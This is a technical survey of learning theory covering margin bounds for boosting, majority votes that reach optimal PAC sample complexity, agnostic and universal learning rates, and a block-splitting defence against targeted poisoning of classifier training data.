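This complexity term depends on how many voters the learner could have chosen from, not on how many are in the vote, so it is no larger for a thousand trees than for five. For infinite classes with VC dimension d, the expression d · ln²(n/d) replaces ln n · ln|H|.

The bound is loose. With a million candidate voters, margins above 0.5 on every training example and 99% confidence, the full formula bounds the error on new data at 35% for 10,000 training examples, 12% for 100,000 and 4.3% for a million. With margins just above 0.05, as in the example of 920 rounds, the bound is still 36% with a million examples. Schapire and colleagues offered the bound as a qualitative explanation of the error curves and said it was too loose for practical predictions.

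### Larger margins with worse results

If large margins are what makes boosting work, an algorithm that produces larger ones should do better. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, put this to the test. Breiman first proved a sharper bound for votes whose smallest training margin is θ. Constants aside, its main term is

ln n · ln|H| / (θ²n)

which is the square of the earlier one, so that 10% becomes 1%. Breiman then designed arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost that drives the smallest margin towards its largest possible value. It produced larger margins than AdaBoost, and its test error was usually worse.

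Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment with 500 rounds in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006). Like Breiman, they tried to keep the voters equally complex by giving every tree exactly 16 leaves. The table lists arc-gv's result first and AdaBoost's second.

| Data set | Smallest margin | Average tree depth | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.64 / 0.61 | 9.7 / 7.9 | 3.0% / 2.5% |
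| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 0.97 / 0.77 | 8.9 / 7.2 | 7.7% / 3.5% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.95 / 0.88 | 7.5 / 7.4 | 1.8% / 1.0% |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 0.53 / 0.49 | 7.4 / 6.7 | 2.4% / 2.0% |
| Splice (DNA) | 0.46 / 0.42 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 3.5% / 3.2% |

Their reply to Breiman is in the middle column. Arc-gv's trees had the same number of leaves as AdaBoost's but were deeper. There are many more deep trees than shallow ones, so arc-gv had in effect chosen from a larger H, which raises the complexity term. Its individual trees also had a larger gap between training and test error on all five data sets. The difference in depth seems a good explanation for arc-gv's higher test error on breast cancer and ionosphere. It is much less convincing for the digits 1 and 7, where the trees were almost equally deep but arc-gv's test error was nearly twice as high.

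Reyzin and Schapire then switched to decision stumps, which are all equally complex. Arc-gv's smallest margin was now larger than AdaBoost's on only three of the five data sets. Its average margins were far lower on all five, ranging from 0.05 to 0.14, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for AdaBoost. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four of the five.

An experiment by Grove and Schuurmans in 1998 had already shown that the complexity of the voters cannot explain every case in which larger margins come with higher test error. They kept the voters that AdaBoost had found and changed only the weights, using linear programming to make the smallest margin as large as possible. The test error usually went up. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues replied in *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin* (2011) that the smallest margin is the wrong number to look at.

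Suppose 1% of training examples have a margin of 0.02 and the rest have margins above 0.3. A bound based on the smallest margin must use θ = 0.02. Counting the low-margin 1% as errors adds about a percentage point to the bound but allows θ = 0.3, which makes 1/θ² smaller by a factor of 225. Wang and colleagues' bound uses the best share of examples to count as errors, and they call the margin at that point the equilibrium margin. They proved that their bound is always lower than Breiman's. In their experiments, AdaBoost usually had a larger equilibrium margin and a lower test error than Grove and Schuurmans' method.

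### How good a margin bound can be

Gao and Zhou (2013) combined the bounds of Schapire and colleagues and of Breiman into one that covers the whole range of margins. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets*, improved it to a form that nobody can improve further except in the constant. Let q be the share of training examples with margin θ or less. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every vote over H and every θ above √(e · ln|H|/n),

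L(MV) ≤ q + c · ( √(q · (A + B)) + C + B )

A = ln(e/q) · ln|H| / (θ²n)

B = ln(e/δ) / n

C = ln(θ²n/ln|H|) · ln|H| / (θ²n)

where c is a constant. When q = 0, only C and B remain, and the bound has nearly the same form as Breiman's.

The bound improves on Gao and Zhou's mainly in A, which has ln(e/q) instead of ln n. With 100,000 examples and q = 10%, that is 3.3 instead of 11.5, so the square root shrinks by a factor of about 1.9. The improvement comes from keeping two terms that Schapire and colleagues dropped in their 1998 proof. Replacing the full vote with a small one distorts the margins on new data and on the sample in nearly the same way, so most of the distortion cancels, whereas they counted it in full on both sides.

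"Asymptotically tight" means that the bound matches a lower bound up to a constant factor. *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) proves the lower bound. For almost any combination of |H|, θ, q and n, it constructs a set of voters and a data distribution for which, with constant probability, some vote has low margins on at most a fraction q of the training sample and an error as large as the formula gives with a smaller c. Every input in the construction has the same correct label, but the voters are varied enough to form a vote that is clearly right on nearly all of the sample and wrong on many other inputs. The two bounds match for every sample size up to 2^(|H|^c), for a small constant c, and the lower bound doesn't apply to larger samples.

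So these quantities alone cannot give a better bound. The bound may still be inaccurate for a given data set, because the constant may be large and real data may not resemble the construction.

For infinite classes with VC dimension d, the best general bound still has a gap. Høgsgaard closed it in July 2026 for votes with no low training margins, which is the case that matters for AdaBoost. If every voter has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ and AdaBoost runs for at least ln(n)/γ² rounds, its worst-case error is of order

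d · ln(nγ²/d) / (nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n

The upper bound is new, and a matching lower bound was already known. Høgsgaard credits conversations with ChatGPT 5.5 for the idea of the proof. If a vote has clear margins on all n training examples but errs on a share ε of new inputs, it has a tiny chance of getting every one of about εn/2 newly drawn examples wrong. If the two samples are then shuffled together, the vote's mistakes must fall exactly on the examples from the second sample. The VC dimension limits how many such patterns votes with clear margins can produce. Unless ε is small, this limit makes such a pattern too unlikely to be consistent with the chance of getting every new example wrong.

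### Votes that abstain when the majority is narrow

Margins can also be used on the new input itself, by declining to answer when the vote is close. Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004), in *Generalization Bounds for Averaged Classifiers*, analysed such a vote over every hypothesis in a finite class H. A hypothesis with error rate r on the sample gets weight e^(−ηr), where η controls how strongly the vote favours the best ones. For each input the algorithm computes

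ℓ(x) = (1/η) · ln(weight for +1 / weight for −1)

The vote returns the sign of ℓ(x) if ℓ(x) is more than Δ from zero, and abstains otherwise. The analysis requires ηΔ to be at most 1/2, so the vote abstains only when the winning label has less than about 62% of the weight.

Stability makes ℓ(x) useful. Replacing one training example changes each hypothesis's sample error by at most 1/n. The logarithm of each side's total weight, divided by η, therefore also changes by at most 1/n, regardless of the number of hypotheses. So ℓ(x) is usually close to the value it would have if the weights used true error rates. When the vote doesn't abstain, it almost always agrees with the vote that uses those true error rates.

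If the best hypothesis has error ε, much worse hypotheses get little weight in the ideal vote, so the good-fraction argument limits that vote's error to about 2ε. Freund and colleagues conclude that their algorithm gives a wrong answer on at most about 2ε of inputs, plus a term that shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n and does not depend on the size of H. It abstains on at most about 5ε of inputs, plus a term that grows with ln|H|.

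With abstention, a rich class therefore leads to missing answers instead of wrong ones. The user can see the missing answers, pass those cases to a person, and estimate their frequency from unlabelled inputs. In the extreme case where H contains every possible labelling, the weight splits exactly evenly on every input outside the sample, so the vote abstains on all of them. A learner that picked one consistent classifier would guess on these inputs without warning the user.

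The factor of two remains because slightly more than half of the good hypotheses can be wrong on the same input, which is just enough to clear the threshold. A clear vote can also be wrong because a single imperfect rule dominates it. Suppose one rule out of a hundred errs on 10% of inputs and all the others err on more than 20%. After a few hundred examples, the best rule is likely to outweigh all the others combined, and the vote then never abstains but still errs on 10% of inputs. Narrow majorities reveal doubt about which hypothesis is best but not noise in the labels. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it needs the sample error of every hypothesis in H. AdaBoost avoids this by using its base learner to find one good hypothesis at a time.

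### What margins explain about boosting

Margins explain why a boosted vote can keep improving after its training error reaches zero, and they also identify votes that fit the sample perfectly but do not generalize. Schapire and colleagues construct such a vote. For each training example, it has one voter that gives that example its correct label and every other input the opposite label. For each positive example it also has a voter that always answers +1, and for each negative example a voter that always answers −1. The vote is right on the whole sample and ties on every other input. With 1,000 examples, its margin is only 0.001 on each of them, far too small for any useful bound.

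By the same theory, boosting should fail only if there is too little data for the complexity of the voters, or if the voters' weighted errors approach one half too quickly for the margins to grow. Wang and colleagues note that boosting eventually overfits when many labels are wrong.

Margins do not explain the success of gradient boosting, the most widely used form of boosting today. Its trees return numbers rather than labels, and each new tree corrects the error left by the earlier ones. Grønlund and colleagues compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a popular gradient booster, running both for 200 rounds with the same number of leaves per tree.

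| Data set | Mean margin, AdaBoost | Mean margin, LightGBM | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | 0.170 | 0.028 | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Boone | 0.311 | 0.082 | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Higgs | 0.075 | 0.018 | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.148 | 0.142 | 26.8% | 26.0% |

LightGBM had smaller margins and lower test errors than AdaBoost on all four data sets. Reyzin and Schapire's reply to Breiman doesn't explain this result, because LightGBM's trees were no shallower than AdaBoost's, and on the three large data sets they were slightly deeper.

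The margins are small because most LightGBM trees barely change most predictions. On Forest Cover, only about one output in 5,000 was close to the largest that its tree could give. Suppose the first tree correctly outputs 1 on some input and the next 99 trees output 0. With equal weights, the margin falls from 1 to 0.01 and 1/θ² rises from 1 to 10,000, even though none of the 99 added outputs has the wrong sign.

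Grønlund and colleagues proved a refined bound that accounts for the size of the outputs. If every training example has one such tree in its favour and 99 that output 0, the refined bound has 100 in place of 10,000. It is never worse than Gao and Zhou's bound by more than a constant factor, and it ranks LightGBM and AdaBoost in the same order as their test errors. Grønlund and colleagues caution that this is not final proof that LightGBM succeeds because of its many small outputs.

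## Votes that learn from the fewest possible examples

Margin bounds apply to a vote after it has been trained. Other work designs the training so that the vote provably needs about the fewest examples possible for any learner. This work mostly assumes the realizable setting, in which some classifier in the class H makes no mistakes.

The natural method there is to return any consistent classifier. If H has VC dimension d, then with probability at least 1 − δ over n examples, every consistent classifier has an error of at most order

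(d · ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n

No learner can guarantee an error below order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / n

The term with δ reflects the chance of an unlucky sample. If two classifiers differ on only 1% of inputs, the learner needs 459 examples to be 99% sure of seeing one of those inputs. The term with d arises because H can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. If those inputs are rare, the learner has to guess the labels of the ones it hasn't seen.

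The two formulas differ by a factor of ln(n/d), which is about 9 for a million examples and d = 100. For decades nobody knew whether a better learner could avoid this factor. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, proved that a majority vote can, and later work simplified the vote to just three voters.

### How a consistent classifier can waste examples

Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely inputs, the correct label is always 0, and H contains every classifier that gives the label 1 to at most ten inputs. H has VC dimension d = 10. A sample of n = 10,000 examples misses about 13 of the inputs on average. A badly chosen consistent classifier gives the label 1 to ten of those, so its error is 10/2,000 = 0.5%, which is five times d/n. With more examples and a suitable number of inputs, the ratio grows like ln(n/d).

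That choice is perverse, since H also contains the classifier that always answers 0. But Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) note in *Majority-of-Three* that for some classes, no proper learner, meaning one that must return a member of H, achieves the optimal error. We can see how by changing the example so that every classifier in H gives the label 1 to exactly ten inputs, and adding ten inputs that have probability zero and are the only ones whose correct label is 1. After 10,000 examples, about 23 inputs remain unseen, including these ten, and the data don't distinguish the ten from the rest. A proper learner must still give the label 1 to ten inputs. If the true ten were picked at random, nearly six of its choices will be wrong on average. Answering 0 everywhere would have an error of zero, but that classifier is not in H.

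A vote over members of H need not belong to H. In the first example, suppose we split the 10,000 examples into three equal parts and train one consistent classifier on each. Each voter can still have an error of 0.5%, but it can be wrong only on inputs missing from its own part, and a part misses any given input with probability 19%. So wherever one voter is wrong, another is also wrong with probability at most 19%, and two voters err together on at most 19% × 0.5% ≈ 0.09% of inputs on average. The vote is wrong only where some pair is wrong, so its average error is at most 0.28%, whichever consistent classifiers the training rule chooses. By the same calculation, the vote's average error is below 3.4 · d/n for any number of equally likely inputs, so the bound no longer has the logarithm.

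### From thousands of voters to three

Proving this for every class took much longer. The first big step was Hans Simon's in 2015. Take a classifier that errs on a share r of inputs, and train a second one on n fresh examples. About rn of these fall where the first classifier is wrong, and the second is right on all of them. By the standard bound, the second classifier's error within that region is at most of order d · ln(rn/d)/(rn). Multiplying by r gives the chance that both are wrong:

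(d/n) · ln(rn/d)

If r is of order (d/n) · ln(n/d), as the standard bound allows, the remaining factor is ln(ln(n/d)). When n/d is a million, this reduces the factor from ln(n/d) ≈ 13.8 to about 2.6.

Simon extended the argument to a majority vote over 2K − 1 classifiers, which is wrong only if at least K of them are wrong. Raising K by one applies another logarithm to the inverse of the target error, but it also increases a constant factor, which is 4^K · √K in the version of the bound that Hanneke quotes. For K from 1 to 4 and a target error of 1 in 65,536, the base-2 logarithms are 16, 4, 2 and 1, while the constant factors are about 4, 23, 111 and 512. The bound for this target error is therefore lowest with a single classifier.

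Hanneke removed the remaining logarithm by using recursion to make r, the first classifier's error, smaller. If r is already of order d/n, then rn/d and its logarithm are constants. The learner divides the voters into three equal groups and sets aside three pieces of the data, one for each group. A group's voters never train on its piece, but every voter in the other two groups does. Within each group, the same scheme applies to a smaller sample, so one can assume by induction that the group's vote has an error of order d/n. By Simon's argument, a group's vote and a voter from another group are then rarely both wrong on the same example.

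When the full vote is wrong, at least one group's vote is also wrong. That group holds only a third of the voters, so at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of all voters are outside it and wrong, which is a quarter of the voters there. If we pick a group at random and then a random voter outside it, the group's vote and the voter are both wrong with probability at least 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The full vote's error is therefore at most twelve times the average rate of these joint mistakes, and Hanneke chooses the constants so that this rate is at most a twelfth of the error bound to be proved.

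The scheme takes too much computation for practical use. With about a million (4^10) examples, it trains 3^10 = 59,049 classifiers, each on about two-thirds of the data. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that ordinary bagging also attains the optimal order. For n examples and failure probability δ, bagging needs only 18 · ln(2n/δ) random resamples, which is 316 for the same sample at 95% confidence. Each resample can contain between 0.02n and n draws.

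Larsen compares the bagged vote with an imaginary vote over every possible resample. On inputs where more than two-thirds of the imaginary voters are right, the majority vote of t voters drawn at random is wrong with probability at most e^(−t/18), by Hoeffding's inequality. Larsen then shows that a third or more of the imaginary voters are wrong on very few inputs. The proof sorts the resamples into overlapping groups with a structure like Hanneke's. If a third of all voters are wrong on an input, then at least a twelfth of the groups each have at least a twelfth of their voters wrong on it. A strengthened version of Hanneke's argument shows that this happens on very few inputs.

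The theorem gave bagging a guarantee roughly 26 years after Breiman introduced it. But it assumes that labels are noiseless and that each voter makes no mistakes on its own resample, so it explains little about bagging's success on noisy data.

In 2024, Aden-Ali and colleagues studied the smallest useful majority vote, which combines three consistent classifiers, each trained on a separate third of the data. They proved that its error, averaged over samples, is of order d/n. Their high-probability bound had an extra doubly logarithmic factor, which they conjectured to be unnecessary.

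It matters that the three voters train on separate thirds of the data. Simon's original three voters trained on the first third, the first two-thirds and all of the data. Two of them therefore had more examples, but Aden-Ali and colleagues show that the error of this nested vote can be of order (d/n) · ln(ln(n/d)). The second voter's data include the first voter's, so a training rule chosen to do badly can repeat the first voter's mistakes wherever the new examples do not rule them out.

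### Why three consistent classifiers are enough

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture in June. Their proof takes only a few pages.

Split the sample into three blocks of m = n/3 examples and apply the same consistent training rule to each. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the sets of inputs on which the three voters are wrong. A wrong vote needs two wrong voters, so

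L(MV) ≤ P(E₁ ∩ E₂) + P(E₁ ∩ E₃) + P(E₂ ∩ E₃)

Bounding one of these overlaps is enough. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier learned from a random block errs on x. The blocks are independent, so two voters both err on x with probability p(x)², and the average overlap is E[p(x)²].

The next step is to show that few inputs have a large p(x). Fix a level a and let G be the set of inputs with p(x) > a. By definition, a voter errs on more than a share a of G on average. But if G has probability β, a block contains about βm examples from G, and the voter is right on all of them. The standard bound for consistent classifiers says that such a voter is very unlikely to err on a large share of G when βm is large. Both statements can hold only if G is small, and working out the constants gives

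P[p(x) > a] ≤ (160/(a · m)) · (d · ln(e/a) + 1)

The mean of p(x)² is the integral of 2a · P[p(x) > a] over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound, which leaves

E[p(x)²] ≤ (320/m) · ∫ (d · ln(e/a) + 1) da = 320 · (2d + 1)/m

This has no logarithm of n. But the average error of a voter, E[p(x)], is the integral of P[p(x) > a] without the extra factor of a, so the 1/a stays in the integral and produces a logarithm of n.

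The factor-of-two bound cannot give this result, because the voters' average error can be of order (d/n) · ln(n/d), and doubling it keeps the logarithm. The earlier second-order bound, four times the joint error, keeps it too. Two random draws from three equally weighted voters pick the same voter a third of the time, so the joint error includes a third of the average error. The proof avoids this by counting only pairs of different voters.

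A bound on the average overlap does not yet give high confidence. Markov's inequality could limit the chance of a bad sample to δ, but only by multiplying the bound by 1/δ, which is 1,000 for δ = 0.1%. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy therefore bound higher powers of the overlap. The q-th power of P(E₁ ∩ E₂) is the chance that q fresh inputs all fall in both error sets. Its mean is E[p(x₁, …, x_q)²], where p is now the chance that a single voter errs on all q inputs.

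They break this chance into steps: the chance of a mistake on x₁, then on x₂ given a mistake on x₁, and so on. The argument about G works at each step, except that ln(e/p) replaces the 1, where p is the chance of all the earlier mistakes together. Rare conditions thus weaken the bound, but only logarithmically. After q steps,

E[P(E₁ ∩ E₂)^q] ≤ (62,400 · (d + q)/m)^q

The three overlaps together, measured by the q-th root of the mean q-th power, are at most 9 × 62,400 · (d + q)/n = 561,600 · (d + q)/n. By Markov's inequality for the q-th power, the vote's error exceeds e times this amount with probability at most e^(−q). Setting q to ln(1/δ), rounded up, makes this probability at most δ. For δ = 0.1%, q is 7, so high confidence now adds 7 to d and costs a factor of e, instead of a factor of 1,000. After rounding up the constants, with probability at least 1 − δ,

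L(MV) ≤ 10,000,000 · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

Rawal first found a longer proof. The two then gave GPT-5.5 Pro a short list of hints from that proof and ran the prompt many times. One of the answers led to the step-by-step argument above. In informal tests without the hints, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Claude Opus 4.8 produced a complete proof.

*The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) uses *Majority-of-three* votes as the members of a randomized vote of five. This larger vote also has an average error of optimal order, and its pattern of mistakes on 2n examples reveals only on the order of d bits about which half it trained on.

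### What a constant of ten million means

With d = 10 and 95% confidence, the error bound for three voters is above 100% until the sample exceeds 130 million examples, so the theorem doesn't justify splitting a sample of 10,000 in three. The constant comes from a proof written to be short, and the vote may do far better than the bound, as it does in the example with 2,000 inputs.

Other votes come with much better constants. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, start from the one-inclusion graph predictor, a learner whose average error is already at most about d/n. They train it on the first n/4 examples, then on the first n/4 + 1, and so on up to n − 1, and take a majority vote over the results. Leaving out the shortest prefixes matters. If the error after t examples is d/t, the errors add up to about d · ln n over all prefixes,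 but only to d · ln 4 ≈ 1.4d over those from n/4 onwards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the voters' average error is at most

4.82 · (d + ln(2/δ)) / n

The factor of two then gives the vote a bound with 9.64 in place of 4.82. The simple bound is enough here because the voters' average error already has no logarithm. Hanneke and colleagues use the same kind of vote for problems with up to ℓ correct answers per input. The factor then becomes ℓ + 1, though their bound still contains a logarithm.

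The table shows how many examples each guarantee requires for an error of 1% with 99% confidence, when d = 10.

| Learner | Examples |
|---|---|
| Any learner, at least | 456 |
| Vote over one-inclusion predictors | 14,700 |
| One consistent classifier | 59,500 |
| Vote of three consistent classifiers | 14.6 billion |

The figure for one consistent classifier comes from the version of the classical bound that Rawal and Zhivotovskiy use in their proof. The logarithm in that bound makes it worse than their bound for three voters only when the target error is below e^(−1,000,000). The theorem about three voters settles how the necessary number of examples grows, but the classical bound is the better choice for anyone who needs an actual guarantee from a consistent classifier.

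### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic setting, the natural single classifier is the one with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Let τ be the lowest error rate in H. With probability at least 1 − δ, this classifier's error exceeds τ by at most order

√((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

No learner can improve on this order in the worst case, even if it may leave H, so a vote has no logarithm to remove. A finer bound, which Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, give, explains where the logarithm went. The excess over τ is at most of order

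√(τ · (d · ln(1/τ) + ln(1/δ)) / n) + (d · ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n

The second term is the same as in the realizable setting, including its logarithm, but it shrinks like 1/n and soon becomes small next to the first. With τ = 10%, d = 10 and 100,000 examples, the parts of the first and second terms that depend on d are about 0.5% and 0.1%, ignoring constants. The first term also contains a logarithm, ln(1/τ), but it is 2.3 here and does not grow with n.

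It does matter when τ is small. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy prove that no proper learner can always avoid the factor √ln(1/τ), which is 2.6 at τ = 0.1%. Their own method, which is not a vote, avoids it by finding pairs of nearly optimal classifiers that often disagree, then training one classifier for inputs on which some pair disagrees and another for the rest. This left a factor of ln⁵(n/d) in the second term, which is about 66,000 when n/d is 10,000.

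In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed that factor as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to one half, their learner's error is at most

τ + 700,000,000 · ( √(τ · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n )

This matches the lower bound up to a constant for every τ. They average the outputs of an agnostic version of the one-inclusion predictor over growing prefixes, much like the 2023 vote. But they could not finish with a plain majority vote, because the bound on its error is twice the average error. Doubling doesn't change the order of the bound when τ = 0, but when τ is 10%, it gives a bound of at least 20%, however large the sample.

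Instead, they choose the threshold from data. Their classifier answers +1 if the average score is above a cut-off, and they pick the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on a separate third of the sample. This works because the error rate of a uniformly random cut-off equals the average error, so at least one cut-off does no worse than that average. For example, Bax's three voters from earlier each err on 10% of inputs, and their majority errs on 15%. Suppose the correct label is +1 on half of that 15% and −1 on the other half. Then requiring one, two (the majority) or three votes for +1 gives error rates of 7.5%, 15% and 7.5%, whose mean is 10%.

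The same device works on a problem where minimizing the training error can fail. A partial concept class contains classifiers that are undefined on some inputs, such as a linear rule that gives no answer close to its boundary, and an undefined answer counts as a mistake. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, Zou (2026) proved that order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples suffice to come within ε of the best classifier's error in such a class. This matches the bound for ordinary classes and improves on the previous bound for partial classes by a factor of up to ln²(d/ε). Zou also averages predictors trained on different amounts of data and then chooses a threshold.

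Two other results from 2026 need no vote or average at all. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, assume that H contains the best classifier that any method could achieve, and that inputs whose labels are close to a coin flip are rare. A parameter α between 0 and 1 describes how rare. The optimal excess error is then of order

((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)^(1/(2 − α))

The exponent moves from 1/2, as in the agnostic setting, towards 1, as in the realizable setting. The classical analysis of minimizing the training error left a logarithmic gap here that remained for twenty years. Their learner closes the gap by dividing the inputs into regions by noise level and returning a single member of H that meets an error limit in each region. Returning a member of H makes the learner proper, which they call surprising because no proper learner is optimal in the realizable setting.

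Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study noiseless labels that follow a rule outside H. Suppose any two classifiers in H differ on at most K inputs. Their learner combines memorized training labels with a classifier of low training error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for fixed d and δ it needs about K^(1/3)/ε examples, while an earlier method that only memorized labels needed about K/ε. At K = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that is 1,000 examples instead of 100,000. If K is infinite, the number of examples needed returns to order 1/ε², as with noisy labels.

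## Votes in which a minority of members may be spoiled

Several learning methods rely on the idea behind the good-fraction bound, that a clear majority of good voters can outvote a few useless ones. Their designers expect unlucky samples or an attacker to spoil some voters, and arrange the training so that fewer than half are spoiled.

### Learning curves that fall exponentially

The guarantees in the previous section hold for the worst data distribution, which can change with the sample size. In practice the distribution usually stays the same while the sample grows. For this case, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that the best achievable error in the realizable setting can fall at only three rates, depending on the class H: exponentially in n, like 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. The constants in these rates may depend on the distribution.

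The exponential rate comes from a vote over learners that are individually much less reliable. Suppose grades are whole numbers from 0 upwards with no maximum, and the pass mark is an unknown whole number. A learner predicts "fail" until a student passes. If that student's grade is x, the pass mark must be one of the x + 1 whole numbers from 0 to x. The learner then switches to the halving algorithm, which makes at most log2(x + 1) further mistakes. The learner therefore stops making mistakes eventually, but we can't know in advance when.

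Bousquet and colleagues prove that such a learner exists whenever H has no infinite Littlestone tree. An infinite Littlestone tree is an endless plan for asking about inputs, in which each input depends on the earlier answers and, whatever the answers, some classifier in H fits all those given up to any point. If the pass mark can be any real number between 0 and 100, one can ask about 50, then 25 or 75, and so on, so an infinite tree exists. For these thresholds, the best rate is 1/n.

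On random examples, the learner's classifier stops changing after its last mistake, and from then on its error is zero. The chance that its error is still above zero after t examples therefore tends to zero, perhaps very slowly, so at some batch size t* it is below 1/4. We then split n examples into k = n/t* batches, train one classifier on each, and take a majority vote. If more than half of the voters have zero error, the good-fraction bound is zero, so the vote has zero error too.

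The vote can have a positive error only if at least half of the batches produce a bad voter. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of this is at most

exp(−k/8)

With t* = 50, a sample of 5,000 gives 100 voters and a failure chance of at most 4 in a million. Doubling the sample lowers this bound to about 1 in 70 billion.

Hoeffding's inequality requires independence, but separately trained voters tend to err together on hard inputs. The proof avoids this problem by considering only whether each voter has zero error overall. This depends only on the voter's own batch, so it is independent across voters.

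The learner still has to find a good batch size, since t* depends on the unknown distribution. Bousquet and colleagues use half of the data for training and half for testing. For each batch size, they count the voters that make at least one mistake on the test half, and they choose the smallest size at which fewer than a quarter do. A voter with zero error makes no mistakes on the test half, so a sufficient batch size is very likely to qualify. A smaller size could also qualify if its voters' errors are too rare to show up. But only finitely many sizes are smaller than the sufficient one, so for a given distribution there is some error level, say 1%, that enough voters at every bad size exceed. With 5,000 test examples, a voter with an error above 1% has a chance below 10⁻²¹ of making no mistakes. The chance of choosing a bad size therefore also falls exponentially. *Multiclass Learnability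 Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) shows that the same proof works with more than two labels.

### Nine-tenths majorities for noisy labels

Hanneke and Moran extended the theory to the agnostic setting in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (January 2026). The table compares the best rates for classes with at least three classifiers. For noisy labels, the rate is for the error in excess of the lowest error in H. A VCL tree is like a Littlestone tree, except that each question covers one more input than the last and every labelling of those inputs must remain possible.

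| Class H | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | Exponential | Just short of exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | Faster than 1/√n |
| Infinite VCL tree | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

The second row again uses a vote over batches. Suppose first that H comes arbitrarily close to the best possible classifier, which picks the likelier label on every input. A voter is good if its error equals that of this classifier. With noisy labels, a good voter may still err on 10% of inputs, and the good-fraction bound on the vote's error would then be at least 20%. The proof avoids this doubling because each good voter picks the likelier label on essentially every input where one label is likelier, so if good voters hold a majority, the vote also picks that label.

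Noise is a problem in training because the base learner is designed for labels that some classifier in H can produce. Hanneke and Moran therefore discard the labels of each batch. For a batch of b inputs, they train one classifier on each of the 2^b possible labellings, including the one the best classifier would give, and keep the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on separate data. A batch of 10 inputs requires 1,024 classifiers and a batch of 50 requires about 10¹⁵, so the method is a proof of what is possible rather than a practical algorithm.

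Choosing the batch size is also harder, since even good voters now make mistakes on the test data. The rule takes the smallest size at which at least nine-tenths of the voters are not clearly worse than any voter from a larger size. At a sufficient size, each batch has a more than 99% chance of containing a good version, so nine-tenths of the voters pass easily once there is enough data. If the chance is below 70%, at least 15% of the voters are very likely to be detectably worse, and the size fails the test. The selected size therefore gives a good voter at least 70% of the time, and with enough data at least 68% of the actual voters are good. Requiring nine-tenths of the voters to pass, rather than just over half, leaves room for bad voters whose faults are too small to detect.

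If no classifier in H comes close to the best possible error, it is no longer enough for a majority of the voters to have the lowest error in H, because they can err in different places. The algorithm then relies on a general-purpose learner whose error approaches the best possible on any distribution, so with enough data it has lower error than every classifier in H. The algorithm uses the last third of the data to choose between this learner and the vote.

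None of these rates gives an error bound for a particular sample, because the constants depend on the distribution. For example, if t* is a million, 100,000 examples do not fill even one batch.

### Training data that an attacker has altered

An attacker can also spoil voters deliberately. For example, a loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data might try to get one particular application approved. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees the training sample and the input the learner must classify, and can then replace up to a fraction η of the training examples.

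The defence splits the sample into t disjoint blocks, trains one voter on each, and takes a majority vote. If the attacker alters k examples, at most k blocks contain an altered example, so at most k voters change. Those voters may change completely, but at least t − k voters are the same as they would have been without the attack.

Let W(x) be the wrong weight on the target input x if nobody had touched the data. The attacker can add at most k/t to it, so the vote errs only if W(x) was already at least 1/2 − k/t. By Markov's inequality,

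error under attack ≤ (average error of clean voters) / (1/2 − k/t)

This bound is the good-fraction bound without the factor of 1 − k/t in the numerator. The factor is missing because the attacker chooses which voters to spoil after seeing x, so no fixed set of voters is good on every input.

### The one-inclusion graph predictor

Each block is small, so the voters need a learner that does well with few examples. The one-inclusion graph predictor, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced, is a natural choice. In the realizable setting, if H has VC dimension d, it predicts the label of a new input from m − 1 examples with an expected error of at most

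d/m

The predictor takes the m − 1 known inputs and the new one, and lists every labelling of these m inputs that H can produce. It connects two labellings with an edge if they differ on exactly one input. The known labels leave either one possible labelling, in which case the prediction is certain, or two that differ only on the new input. In the second case, the predictor follows the direction of the edge between them. It gives every edge a direction in advance, so that at most d edges lead away from any labelling. Such directions always exist when H has VC dimension d.

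The predictor makes a mistake only if the edge for the new input leads away from the true labelling of all m inputs. At most d of the m inputs have such an edge, and the new input is equally likely to be any of the m because they all come from the same distribution. The error is therefore at most d/m.

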